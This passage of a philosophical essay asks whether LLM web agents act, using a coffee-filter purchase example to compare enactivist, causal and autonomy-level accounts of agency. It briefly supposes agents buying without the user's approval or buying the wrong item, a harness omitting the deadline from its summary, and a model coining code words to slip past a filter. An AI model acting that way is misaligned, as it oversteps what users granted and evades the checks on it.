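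Success at new tasks is a harder problem for this argument. A well-known 2021 paper, quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. If models did only that, they should fail when the data contains nothing suitable to stitch together. Shanahan is cautious about nearly every human word applied to models, but he says that cutting and pasting could not solve reasoning problems that are new to a model. He attributes this success to a fairly general ability to complete patterns, which large models acquire. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the most likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck", and completing the pattern doesn't involve meaning.

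So a sceptic can explain some new successes without granting that the model means anything. But this explanation weakens the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus was supposed to reveal its lack of meaning by failing when it mattered. If general pattern completion can let a model solve unfamiliar problems, failure is no longer a reliable test for the absence of meaning. The sceptic has to say that a model could place every order correctly and still mean nothing by it. This position is coherent, but no record of orders could count for or against it.

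Bender and Koller's premise, that the system learns from form alone, also fits web agents less well than it once did. NorthCUA's models learned from screenshots as well as text, and from rewards that depended on what their commands had done. All of this still reaches the model as tokens, as Perrier and Bennett point out, but that format alone can't rule out meaning, because a person's information about coffee filters all arrives as nerve signals.

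Birhane and McGann reply that fluent output is the wrong evidence. They argue that language depends on taking part in a shared activity, in which people constantly check and repair their understanding of one another. They cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. This reply is reasonable for conversation but works less well for purchases, where the evidence is a delivered parcel rather than fluent output.

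They also wrote in 2024 that a model's text generation has no reliable relationship to the real world, and that such a relationship has no way to form and be maintained. A harness that returns the current page to the model after every click provides a way, at least for the part of the world that websites record.

### Having something at stake

The third argument doesn't depend on how well a system performs. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from an idea shared by many earlier definitions, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from this and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

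*Individuality* requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary, because it keeps producing its own parts and membrane.

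*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the active source of what it does. This can't simply mean that it supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition in three lines, given here in slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which each affects the other. The first two lines are symmetrical because system and environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, p is some of the conditions in Q, which the system itself changes for a limited time. For example, a diver on a cliff makes a few muscle movements that change her relation to the edge, and gravity then pulls her down. Her dive is an action because she started it herself, even though halfway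 down her body moves much like that of someone who slipped.

*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its activity by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. For a cell, the basic norm is to keep existing. It has to take in some chemicals and avoid others, or it will fall apart.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. The table shows their verdict alongside three of the cases from 2009.

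| | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes; the movement comes from her body | No; it answers to no norm of hers | No, as regards the tremor |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No; the mother does the moving | Yes; warmth keeps the kitten alive | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
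| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model fails the first condition because its own activity neither produces nor sustains it. It is hard even to say what the individual would be: the text passing through, the fixed set of mathematical operations, or the hardware, which could just as well run something else. The model fails the third condition because developers supply the measure of error it learns from. They think it comes closer to meeting the second. A model answering a prompt only reacts, but its output becomes part of its next input, and with added memory, planning and tools, it can partly shape the conditions it reacts to.

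Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never "realizes" a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look, which fits a chatbot better than a web agent. When a web agent's click fails, the harness sends back an error message or an unchanged page, so the prompt comes from the environment. They could answer that the failure still doesn't matter to the model, and that this was their point.

Birhane and McGann work from the same school, enactivism, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies. They require an agent to be embodied, to participate, and to be precarious, meaning that it has something to lose. "Nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text", they write. Their main example is "algospeak", the coded words that people on social media invent to get past automatic filters, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because the conversations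 matter to them. Birhane and McGann argue that if models felt any such pressure, they would already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

This claim is about behaviour, so a model that coined code words to get past a filter could prove it wrong. But that model would still have no body and nothing to lose, so it would still not meet the theory's conditions. The example therefore illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

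### An automaton that performs tasks

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) criticises sceptical accounts for establishing what language models are not without offering a theory of what happens when people interact with them. Barandiaran and Almendros, however, do offer one. They distinguish operations, actions and tasks, terms that people tend to use loosely. An *operation*, which a machine can carry out, is a sequence of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end state. An *action* is something an agent does for a purpose of its own. A *task* is anything that can be done in either way. Buying coffee filters, for example, is a task. A user who buys them herself performs an action, while a web agent that buys them for her performs an operation.

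"Transforming Agency" calls the model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. In this account, the model has no purposes, but its behaviour is purpose-structured, because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Its behaviour is also purpose-bounded, because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. This would explain how a model can go through the steps of a purchase in the right order without wanting anything.

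From this position, Barandiaran and Almendros reject both popular extremes. They argue that calling a model a "stochastic parrot" underrates what models can do, and also gets parrots wrong, since parrots are living agents with considerable abilities. Neurons also look like dumb random processes when described at a low enough level, so a system's basic mechanism isn't enough to tell us what the whole can do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as agency without intelligence, but Barandiaran and Almendros see the reverse, collective human intelligence without agency.

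Their disagreement with people who call web agents "agents" is smaller than it sounds. They say that language models with the right extensions may already qualify as autonomous agents, if the term means automatic systems that handle a sequence of tasks efficiently. They deny that such a system governs itself as a living being does, but few of the companies that sell web agents would need to claim that it does.

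### Companies, robots and simulated lives

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups such as companies can meet the three enactive conditions for agency because their living members meet them on the group's behalf. This responds to the concern that the enactive account may seem to exclude too much, since a company has no metabolism, yet people routinely say that companies buy, sell and break contracts. She likewise argues that a person closely coupled with a device can form a single agent with it, even though only the person is alive.

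The sceptic can then make the attractive claim that the user and her assistant bought the filters as a single agent. But Tomczyk's argument applies only when the person and the device continuously influence each other, as when someone works through a problem on a computer. It doesn't apply when a user types one request and goes to lunch, so it covers less of what an assistant does as the assistant gets better at working unattended.

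Tomczyk also accepts that an agent's boundary can depend on the observer's purpose. If one treats the cat and her kitten as a single system, the kitten's movement originates inside it, and that system passes all three tests. This flexibility makes the conditions less decisive, because an observer could also count a web agent as part of the company that runs it, and the company, with its living employees, would pass.

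Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and the whole does something the designer finds useful. But they don't restrict agency to living things. Their 2009 paper treats metabolism as the simplest known example of a more general kind of organisation, which something artificial might in principle have, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their proposal as requiring metabolism.

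Chen and Chen (2026) argue in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* that some artificial systems already meet Birhane and McGann's three conditions of embodiment, participation and precariousness. They turn the conditions into criteria they can check by inspecting how a system works. By these criteria, chatbots that keep no memory between conversations fail all three. Personal agents that store notes about their user pass on participation, because each side's responses shape what the other does later, but fail on the other two. Six existing simulations pass all three. In one, four language model agents share a small world, negotiate in words and lose some power every turn, and any agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

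Enactivists can object that a designer wrote the rule about power, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system's own organisation. Chen and Chen require only that the declining state belongs to the same continuing individual, that the individual's actions affect the decline, and that the decline influences what it does next. The dispute is over whether a designer can give a system something to lose, or whether that has to arise from the way the system produces and maintains itself.

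If a designer can, the barrier is fairly low. Suppose a developer gives a web agent a bounded simulated body and a small balance that pays for its computing, tops up the balance after each successful order, and permanently deletes the agent when the money runs out. By criteria like Chen and Chen's, this version might qualify as an agent even though the ordinary one did not. Yet both could send the shop the same order for the same filters. Someone asking whether the system could have interests of its own has reason to care about the difference, but it matters much less for deciding what chose the pack and placed the order.

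## The view that a model in a feedback loop acts

On the second view, picking the $4.29 pack over two cheaper ones in the example order was the web agent's own action. Its commands depended on the goal it had received and on what the page showed, and they would have changed appropriately if the shop had been different. An agent in this sense need not be alive or have anything at stake.

### A test that changes the world

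*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The company is therefore an agent and the rock isn't, even if both produce the best possible result.

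Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only three times in four, and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, the two numbers swap. Given time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, but one that always turns right will not.

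The same idea fits the notation used earlier for the loop, where P describes how the world responds to actions. Let π_P be the policy that a system follows once it has had the chance to learn that the world works according to P. Let V(π, P) be how well a policy π achieves some goal in that world, on average. If the world changes to P′ and the old policy no longer works well, a system that pursues the goal should satisfy

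V(π_P′, P′) > V(π_P, P′)

In words, the policy the system adopts after learning of the change does better in the changed world than its old policy would. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires only that the policy adapt. They then infer which outcome the system is pursuing from how its policy adapts across many experiments.

### When the filters sell out

If the $4.29 pack sells out just before the model clicks "Add to cart", the model could substitute another pack, ask the user or stop. Any of these responses can pass the test, depending on what else the shop has.

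| What the shop has left | A response that serves the request | A response that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Size 4 for $4.79, arriving Friday | Substitute it | Give up |
| Size 4 for $19, arriving Friday | Ask first, since she may prefer to wait | Stop without mentioning it |
| Size 4 for $3.49, arriving Monday | Ask whether Monday will do, or stop and report | Buy it without asking |
| Size 2 only | Stop and report | Buy size 2 |

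The $19 pack is now the cheapest that meets the deadline, so an agent that buys it has done what the user literally asked. Whether it has adapted correctly depends on whether the goal is what she typed or what she wanted.

A single good response is also weak evidence of a goal. A programmer could write a script that moves to the next item whenever the words "out of stock" appear. The script would pass in the first row by luck, but it would buy size 2 filters in the last row. The evidence is stronger if the price, date, size and layout vary and the behaviour still serves the same end.

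An item selling out mostly changes what the agent sees. A purer version of Kenton and colleagues' test would change what the agent's actions do. For example, the shop might accidentally swap two buttons, so that "Add to cart" saves an item to a wish list and "Save for later" puts it in the cart. A recorded sequence of clicks would continue to an empty checkout. An agent that notices "Cart (0)", tries the other button and then continues has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions. The screenshot agents in Yin and colleagues' tests that kept repeating an action without progress failed to adapt in this way.

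Kenton and colleagues, however, say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, because its developers have frozen it and it can no longer adapt. They count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. A web agent's model is usually frozen while it shops, so a strict reader could conclude that the model acts only in combination with its training.

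But a frozen model can still respond to new information in its input. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they note that people can be informed in ordinary language. So can a language model. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, shares three authors with Kenton's paper. It suggests that language models probably reach the highest of Daniel Dennett's four levels of adaptation, learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. A web agent can therefore meet this standard for changes that it notices or is told about during the task. Neither a web agent nor a human shopper will notice a change that leaves no trace on the page, such as a warehouse putting size 2 filters in size 4 boxes.

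### Keeping thermostats out

This sort of test may be too easy. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold and would not have done so if the room were warm, so its output depends on a goal and an observation.

Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat by imagining that its heater cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat qualifies as an agent only if one counts the designers as part of the system. This test is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's definition.

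Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be at a certain temperature. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further requirement for attributing wants, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that the animal wants food brings them together. A thermostat's switching has one simple mechanical explanation that covers every case, so saying that it wants something adds nothing.

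A web agent seems to meet this condition. It might find coffee filters through a search box in one shop, a menu in another and a programming interface in a third, and these sequences of actions are alike in leading to the right filters. They also share a mechanism, next-token prediction, as a sceptic will point out, but that mechanism produces everything else the model writes too, so it doesn't distinguish these sequences from the rest.

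*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires instead that an agent be able to model what would happen if it took different actions. A thermostat has no such model. A web agent that writes "the cheaper pack would arrive on Monday" before choosing the more expensive one appears to have something like one, at least if its written reasoning guides the choice.

Other defenders count simple systems as agents, but to different degrees. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They distinguish several respects in which systems differ, including how wide a range of options they have, how much influence their actions have, and how quickly and effectively they adapt. The ranking can change from one respect to another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, pursues its goal more coherently than people do but has far fewer options.

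Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reduces such differences to five dimensions. His criteria give the agent in the coffee filters example a mixed profile:

| Dimension | What it requires | The agent buying filters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations and despite disturbances | Yes, at least minimally |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Learns a great deal, but waits for a request |
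| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's intervention | Low while the user supervises, higher if nobody does |
| Planning | Taking steps for the sake of what they make possible later | Yes, over the length of an order |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

Dung holds that a system without goal-directedness is not an agent, while the other four dimensions of agency can vary independently. He says a language model without tools lacks efficacy because it only produces text for others to use. Connecting it to a browser changes that. If the model orders a parcel, warehouse staff still have to ship it, as they would if the user had placed the order herself.

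On this account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. A cat starts its own behaviour and a web agent doesn't, but the web agent may plan further ahead. If it does, neither has more agency overall, and there is no single answer to how much of an agent either one is.

### Learning to act for the sake of results

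*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on its history. The system must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it leads to.

Butlin contrasts two neural networks. AlexNet learned to label pictures. During training it received the correct label after each attempt, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games, where a move might score nothing but put the player in a position to score later. DQN had to learn about such delayed consequences, which AlexNet's training did not require. Butlin therefore counts DQN as an agent and AlexNet as a system that merely performs a function, as a heart does.

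DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects this estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simple shopping program earns 1 for a completed order and 0 for anything else. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let each correction remove the whole error. After the first order, clicking "Place order" has an estimated value of 1. After the second order, the estimated value of the click just before it rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After the third, the value of the click before that rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program eventually assigns a positive value to putting filters in the cart, which earns nothing directly but leads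 to a completed order.

A model trained only to predict text doesn't qualify on this account, since its predictions during training don't affect what it reads next. Butlin also rules out a system that learned to copy a real agent perfectly through supervised imitation, because he says talk of instrumental value would only be an interpretation of what the copy had learned.

By Butlin's criterion, the NorthCUA models became agents during their third stage of training. The first two stages used imitation, but the third rewarded whole attempts according to the result, much as Monte Carlo control does. Butlin accepts that method as sufficient for agency even though it doesn't track which state each action leads to. The models would count as agents even though the third stage raised the largest one's success rate on web tasks by only about four percentage points. They would still be agents if they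 were frozen afterwards, because their outputs would still come from the right kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin on this last point.

Training history may not matter this much. If two web agents would respond identically to every change in every shop, it seems odd to say that only one of them buys anything. Butlin argues that history matters because it sets a standard by which the system itself can succeed or fail, as natural selection does for a heart. This is a good reason to consider training when asking what an agent's goal is, but a weaker reason to deny that the imitator chose the pack.

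In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada also treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, but asks separately whether such an agent can deserve praise or blame.

### Real goals and as-if goals

The test shows that a system behaves as if it had a goal. Philosophers who think this also requires the right internal states can accept every result of the test and still want to examine those states. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that on their view having a belief is like having a virus, while on the rival view it is more like having style or talent.

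Dung takes his minimal sense of goals from Dennett, but holds that goals are objective patterns in behaviour that an interpreter picks out, rather than things that exist only for the interpreter. There may be more than one such pattern. Dung thinks the goal that best predicts a large model trained only on text is accurate text prediction. For a web agent, "it wants to get size 4 filters by Friday" is much more useful, because it predicts what the agent will do in a shop nobody has described to it. A determined sceptic can still say that the agent is predicting what a competent shopper would write, and for many purchases the two descriptions will predict the same behaviour.

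Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some systems have beliefs and desires even by the more demanding standard. They consider language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants record their observations and aims in English. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

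According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are internal states that have content, cause things, and largely follow the rules of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the sentences in a Smallville inhabitant's memory can be true or false, affect what the inhabitant does next, and combine much as beliefs and desires do. They say that most other theories of belief and desire have weaker requirements. The main exceptions require conscious experience, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt is necessary for belief or desire.

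The harness in the coffee filters example similarly keeps a goal and a history, though for minutes instead of days. It therefore behaves more steadily than a bare model, whose dispositions Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call "often fleeting". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also treat whether a model has dispositions to act as a separate question from whether it has internal representations.

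Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to deal with marionettes. A puppet can appear to want many things, but each of its movements happens because the puppeteer has beliefs and desires about that very movement. They suggest that nothing whose behavior is explained this way has a real mental life. They accept that, by this condition, companies don't really have beliefs either. When Microsoft sues, for example, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's action.

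This condition mostly does not apply to a web agent. The user wanted filters, but she had no beliefs about the click on b45 and may not have known that the page had such a button. Her approval of the total is different, since the order went through partly because of what she believed about it. An agent that asked her to approve every click would be close to a puppet.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think there is a stronger case that the whole agent has beliefs and desires than that the bare model inside it does. If they are wrong, and the model controls the agent like a puppeteer, then the beliefs and desires belong to the model, which is still an artificial system.

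Having real beliefs and desires may not be enough for acting for reasons. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to look ahead. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. In his view, a system would have intentional agency if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to achieve it. A language model can write that it has reconsidered, but it is hard to find out whether reconsidering changed its decision.

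### A goal that one sentence can replace

If the user types "get tea instead" halfway to the checkout, the agent will normally search for tea. This may suggest that it never had a goal and was only doing whatever anyone told it to do.

Experiments on animals suggest a different reading. To find out whether a rat presses a lever from habit or to get food, psychologists train it to press, then separately make the food unpleasant to it. If the rat then presses less, even before the lever has produced any of the unpleasant food, it was pressing for the food. Dung cites such experiments as a way to detect goal-directed control. The equivalent for a web agent is to tell it, after it has filled the cart, that the user has found a box of filters in a cupboard. If the agent stops, rather than going on to the checkout as it would from habit, it was filling the cart to get her the filters. So when a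 sentence easily redirects an agent, that is evidence that the stated goal was controlling its behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues include retargetability, the ability to adapt to new goals, among their measures of adaptation. They treat coherence separately, as the degree to which a system's decisions serve the same goal over time, and note that agents like AutoGPT quickly strayed from their goals. An agent that switches to tea because its user asked shows retargetability, but if it switches because it lost track of the request, it shows poor coherence.

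van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, demand more. They accept that someone else may set a system's first goals, but an agent must also form new ones along the way. An octopus hunting for prey may learn that it does better alongside certain fish, and then start looking for the fish. On their model, three things shape what an agent does and which goals it forms:

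- its accessible history, or what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways in which it can act, which it can extend
- its external environment

The agent's actions and goals change all three in turn.

They conclude that the language model systems of the time were not yet agents by this standard. They examined Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to search the web, read documentation, write code and run real chemistry experiments. It could act only through four modules, and its memory reset before each new experiment. The inhabitants of Smallville had individual histories and changing plans, but they existed only within a simulation. Combining the two designs, and letting the resulting system learn or write new modules, might produce an agent.

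A shopping agent that forgets the order once the filters have shipped resembles Coscientist. An agent that remembered which shops delivered late, wrote its own procedure for checking delivery dates and compared shops before it had a purchase to make would come much closer to being an agent under van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model. But they designed the model to capture a form of autonomy that they think all agents have. Someone who distinguishes agency from autonomy can accept their "no" as an answer about autonomy and still hold that the first agent bought the filters.

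### Acting by producing words

People also act by producing words alone. A manager can hire someone, accept an offer or cancel a contract by dictating letters. When a user clicks "Place order" herself, she only causes her browser to send a message, but she has still ordered something.

The philosopher J. L. Austin developed this point in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise rather than describing one. A passer-by with no authority who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name has not named it. But someone who promises without meaning to keep her word has still promised. So people can sometimes perform an act by speaking even when they lack the intention that normally goes with it, which weakens the argument that an order needs the right intention behind it.

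It doesn't refute that argument, because the insincere promiser knows what a promise is. Austin himself thought that a monkey making a noise just like "go" had not said the word. Someone who thinks a model is in the monkey's position will not find the comparison with the manager helpful.

The manager has authority, understanding and a stake in the outcome, and a web agent may lack all three. The user can give it a kind of authority by signing in and approving the total. Understanding is harder to provide, although the agent understands the task at least well enough in practice to reject a pack that would arrive too late. A stake may matter less than it seems, since a manager with little to lose on her last day still accepts an offer when she dictates the letter. Enactivists would answer that she is still a living being with plenty at stake elsewhere.

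Yu Su, in *Language agents*, thinks the fundamental change from earlier AI agents is the use of language for both thought and communication. In the order for filters, the model could work out in words that Monday was too late and then issue its command in words too. Su also separates tools that only read from tools that change something, such as one that sends meeting invitations. If an agent mishears "Sara" as "Satya" and invites the chief executive, the mistake changes someone's calendar, so on the second view the agent has done the wrong thing as well as got a word wrong.

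### Nerves, muscles and notebooks

The harness performs the clicks, but that doesn't mean it does the acting. A person's nerves and muscles carry out her clicks, and she is still the one who bought the filters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the cerebral cortex, which does most of a person's thinking without being the whole person. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare the modules to a person's tools or body, and on either comparison the agent is the whole system.

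The comparison with a muscle suits a harness that faithfully carries out commands, but some harnesses do more. One that hides expensive products or omits the Friday deadline from its summary helps determine what the agent buys, which a muscle could not do. Kenton and colleagues' method can accommodate this because its results depend on how finely one describes a system. Their example is a program in which one part picks actions and another advises it. The program contains two agents with different aims when described in detail, but is a single agent when described more coarsely.

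Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address before he looked. By the same reasoning, the history that a harness stores and returns to the model is part of the agent's memory.

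The argument extends a mind that Otto already has, so it can't show that a model and a harness together form a mind if neither had one before. It may also suggest that the web agent is an extension of its user, which would make the choice of pack hers. But Otto's notebook is a poor analogy for that, because he wrote the address in it himself, while the user never saw the packs that the agent turned down.

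## The view that agents act with a granted degree of autonomy

The agent that ordered the coffee filters showed its user the total only because the harness held back any click on "Place order". If a developer deleted that rule, the same model would buy the same pack without asking. The third view generalizes from cases like this. Web agents do act, but how autonomously they act depends mostly on the permissions, confirmations and supervision that people set up around the model, and much less on the model. "Autonomy" here has the engineers' sense of working without supervision. In a footnote to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents on the market, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that they mean automation without a human in the loop "rather than independent volition".

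### Agency without intelligence

Someone who holds this view needs a reason to say that the agents act, preferably one that doesn't depend on whether software has beliefs. Floridi (2023) supplies one in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He thinks language models work on the form of a text rather than its meaning, and don't think or understand, but they succeed at tasks and can "learn" to do better. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which affects the world but can't learn to do so better. "We have liberated agency from intelligence", he writes, meaning that acting successfully no longer requires understanding. So Floridi accepts much of what Bender and Koller say about meaning, but denies that it rules out agency. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he proposes asking what kind of agency AI has instead of debating whether it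 really thinks.

His criteria for agency come from a 2004 paper with J. W. Sanders. As *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises them, an artificial agent affects its environment and responds to it, functions without direct external control, and learns from past interactions. The criteria don't mention goals. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria but aren't agents. This is a serious problem for the criteria as a definition, but a smaller one for the third view. A tentacle that does much of its work without direction from the rest of the animal is a reasonable example of delegation, and we can still ask how closely it needs watching, whether we call it an agent or part of one.

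The sociologist Mark Carrigan replied to Floridi's article on his blog two days after it appeared. In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, Carrigan (2023) objects that ChatGPT isn't a free-standing system that directs its own improvement, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. This is a good reason not to say that ChatGPT improves itself, but a weaker reason to deny that it acts, since employees also act while their firms train and direct them.

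Floridi also explains how something without intelligence can succeed. People build surroundings that suit the machine, which he calls enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his work, gives the example of a dishwasher. It cleans plates by a process quite unlike washing by hand, and needs an enclosed box to do it. Similarly, labelled buttons and a saved address in an online shop make a web agent's job easier, so the autonomy a user can sensibly grant the agent depends partly on the shop.

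### Four scales

Floridi doesn't grade agents in that article. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by scoring each system from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- Autonomy runs from acting only as the principal dictates (0), through doing most tasks alone but needing the principal for critical decisions (3), to doing everything without oversight or control (5).
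- Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal (0), through splitting a goal into subgoals (3), to generating new goals without limit (5).
- Generality runs from mastering a single task (1) to doing everything that people can do with their minds (5).

The efficacy score comes from a grid. Count a system's impact as 1 if it is constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. Count its environment as 1 if it is simulated, 2 if the system affects the real world only through people ("mediated"), and 3 if it is physical. Every entry in the grid then fits a simple rule:

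efficacy = impact + environment − 1

The exception is a system that can only observe, which scores 0 anywhere. Intermediate impact in the physical world gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, the score that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign to Waymo's self-driving car. Their four profiles are:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
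| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can't affect anything beyond a game of Go. An autonomy score alone is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, unlike Dung, have no scale for acting for reasons, and they don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

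They also say that one model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and environment developers give it. This is very plausible, but the table doesn't demonstrate it, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are different models and also have different tools. The efficacy scale also fits shopping awkwardly. The environment looks mediated because warehouse staff have to pack the filters, but the charge to the user's card may go through without any human action.

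A bigger difficulty is that the autonomy scale mixes what a system can do with what its principal lets it do. For example, an agent that could handle every purchase alone but has to ask before paying could be given a high score based on its ability or a 3 based on the rule.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only what the user does. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for judging risk inside companies, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

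To show that the level is a design decision, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. Their request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Applied to the filters, with the model and the $4.29 pack held constant, the levels might look like this:

| User's role | Who picks the shop | Who picks the pack | Who confirms payment | How the user can stop the agent |
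|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, perhaps after asking the agent to compare delivery dates | The user, by clicking "Place order" herself | She stops asking it for help |
| 2. Collaborator | Either, under a plan that she can edit | The agent, in a cart that she can change | The user, if she has kept that step | She takes over the browser at any point |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, after asking which shops she likes | The agent, after asking about brands | The user, when the agent asks | She pauses it and requests changes, but can't take over |
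| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | The user, who sees only the finished order | She rejects the order |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Nobody; the agent pays | She uses an emergency off-switch |

The same model can work at every level without retraining, and the shop can receive an order for the same pack at the same price each time. At level 1 the model might contribute one sentence about delivery dates, and most people would call it a tool. At level 5 it does everything from choosing the shop to paying, and it looks more like an independent worker.

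The order described earlier was at level 4 because the agent paused at the total. If the agent had also made the final click, the order would have been at level 5, where the off-switch helps only until the order reaches the shop. The user and the developer don't entirely control the level of autonomy, since a seller can require its own confirmation, as Shopify does at its checkout.

Feng and colleagues point out that a small difference in level of autonomy may make little difference to risk. They compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single approval. The second would appear much safer in a test that counts only unaided success, even though a user could approve with a click. How much safety the approval step adds depends on whether the user might refuse.

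### How much autonomy users grant

Staufer and colleagues assigned autonomy levels to products available at the end of 2025. They relied on documentation, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. They rated chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. ChatGPT agent, which asked for approval at checkout, ranged from 2 to 4. Perplexity's Comet browser, which went ahead once a user had started it, was rated 4 to 5.

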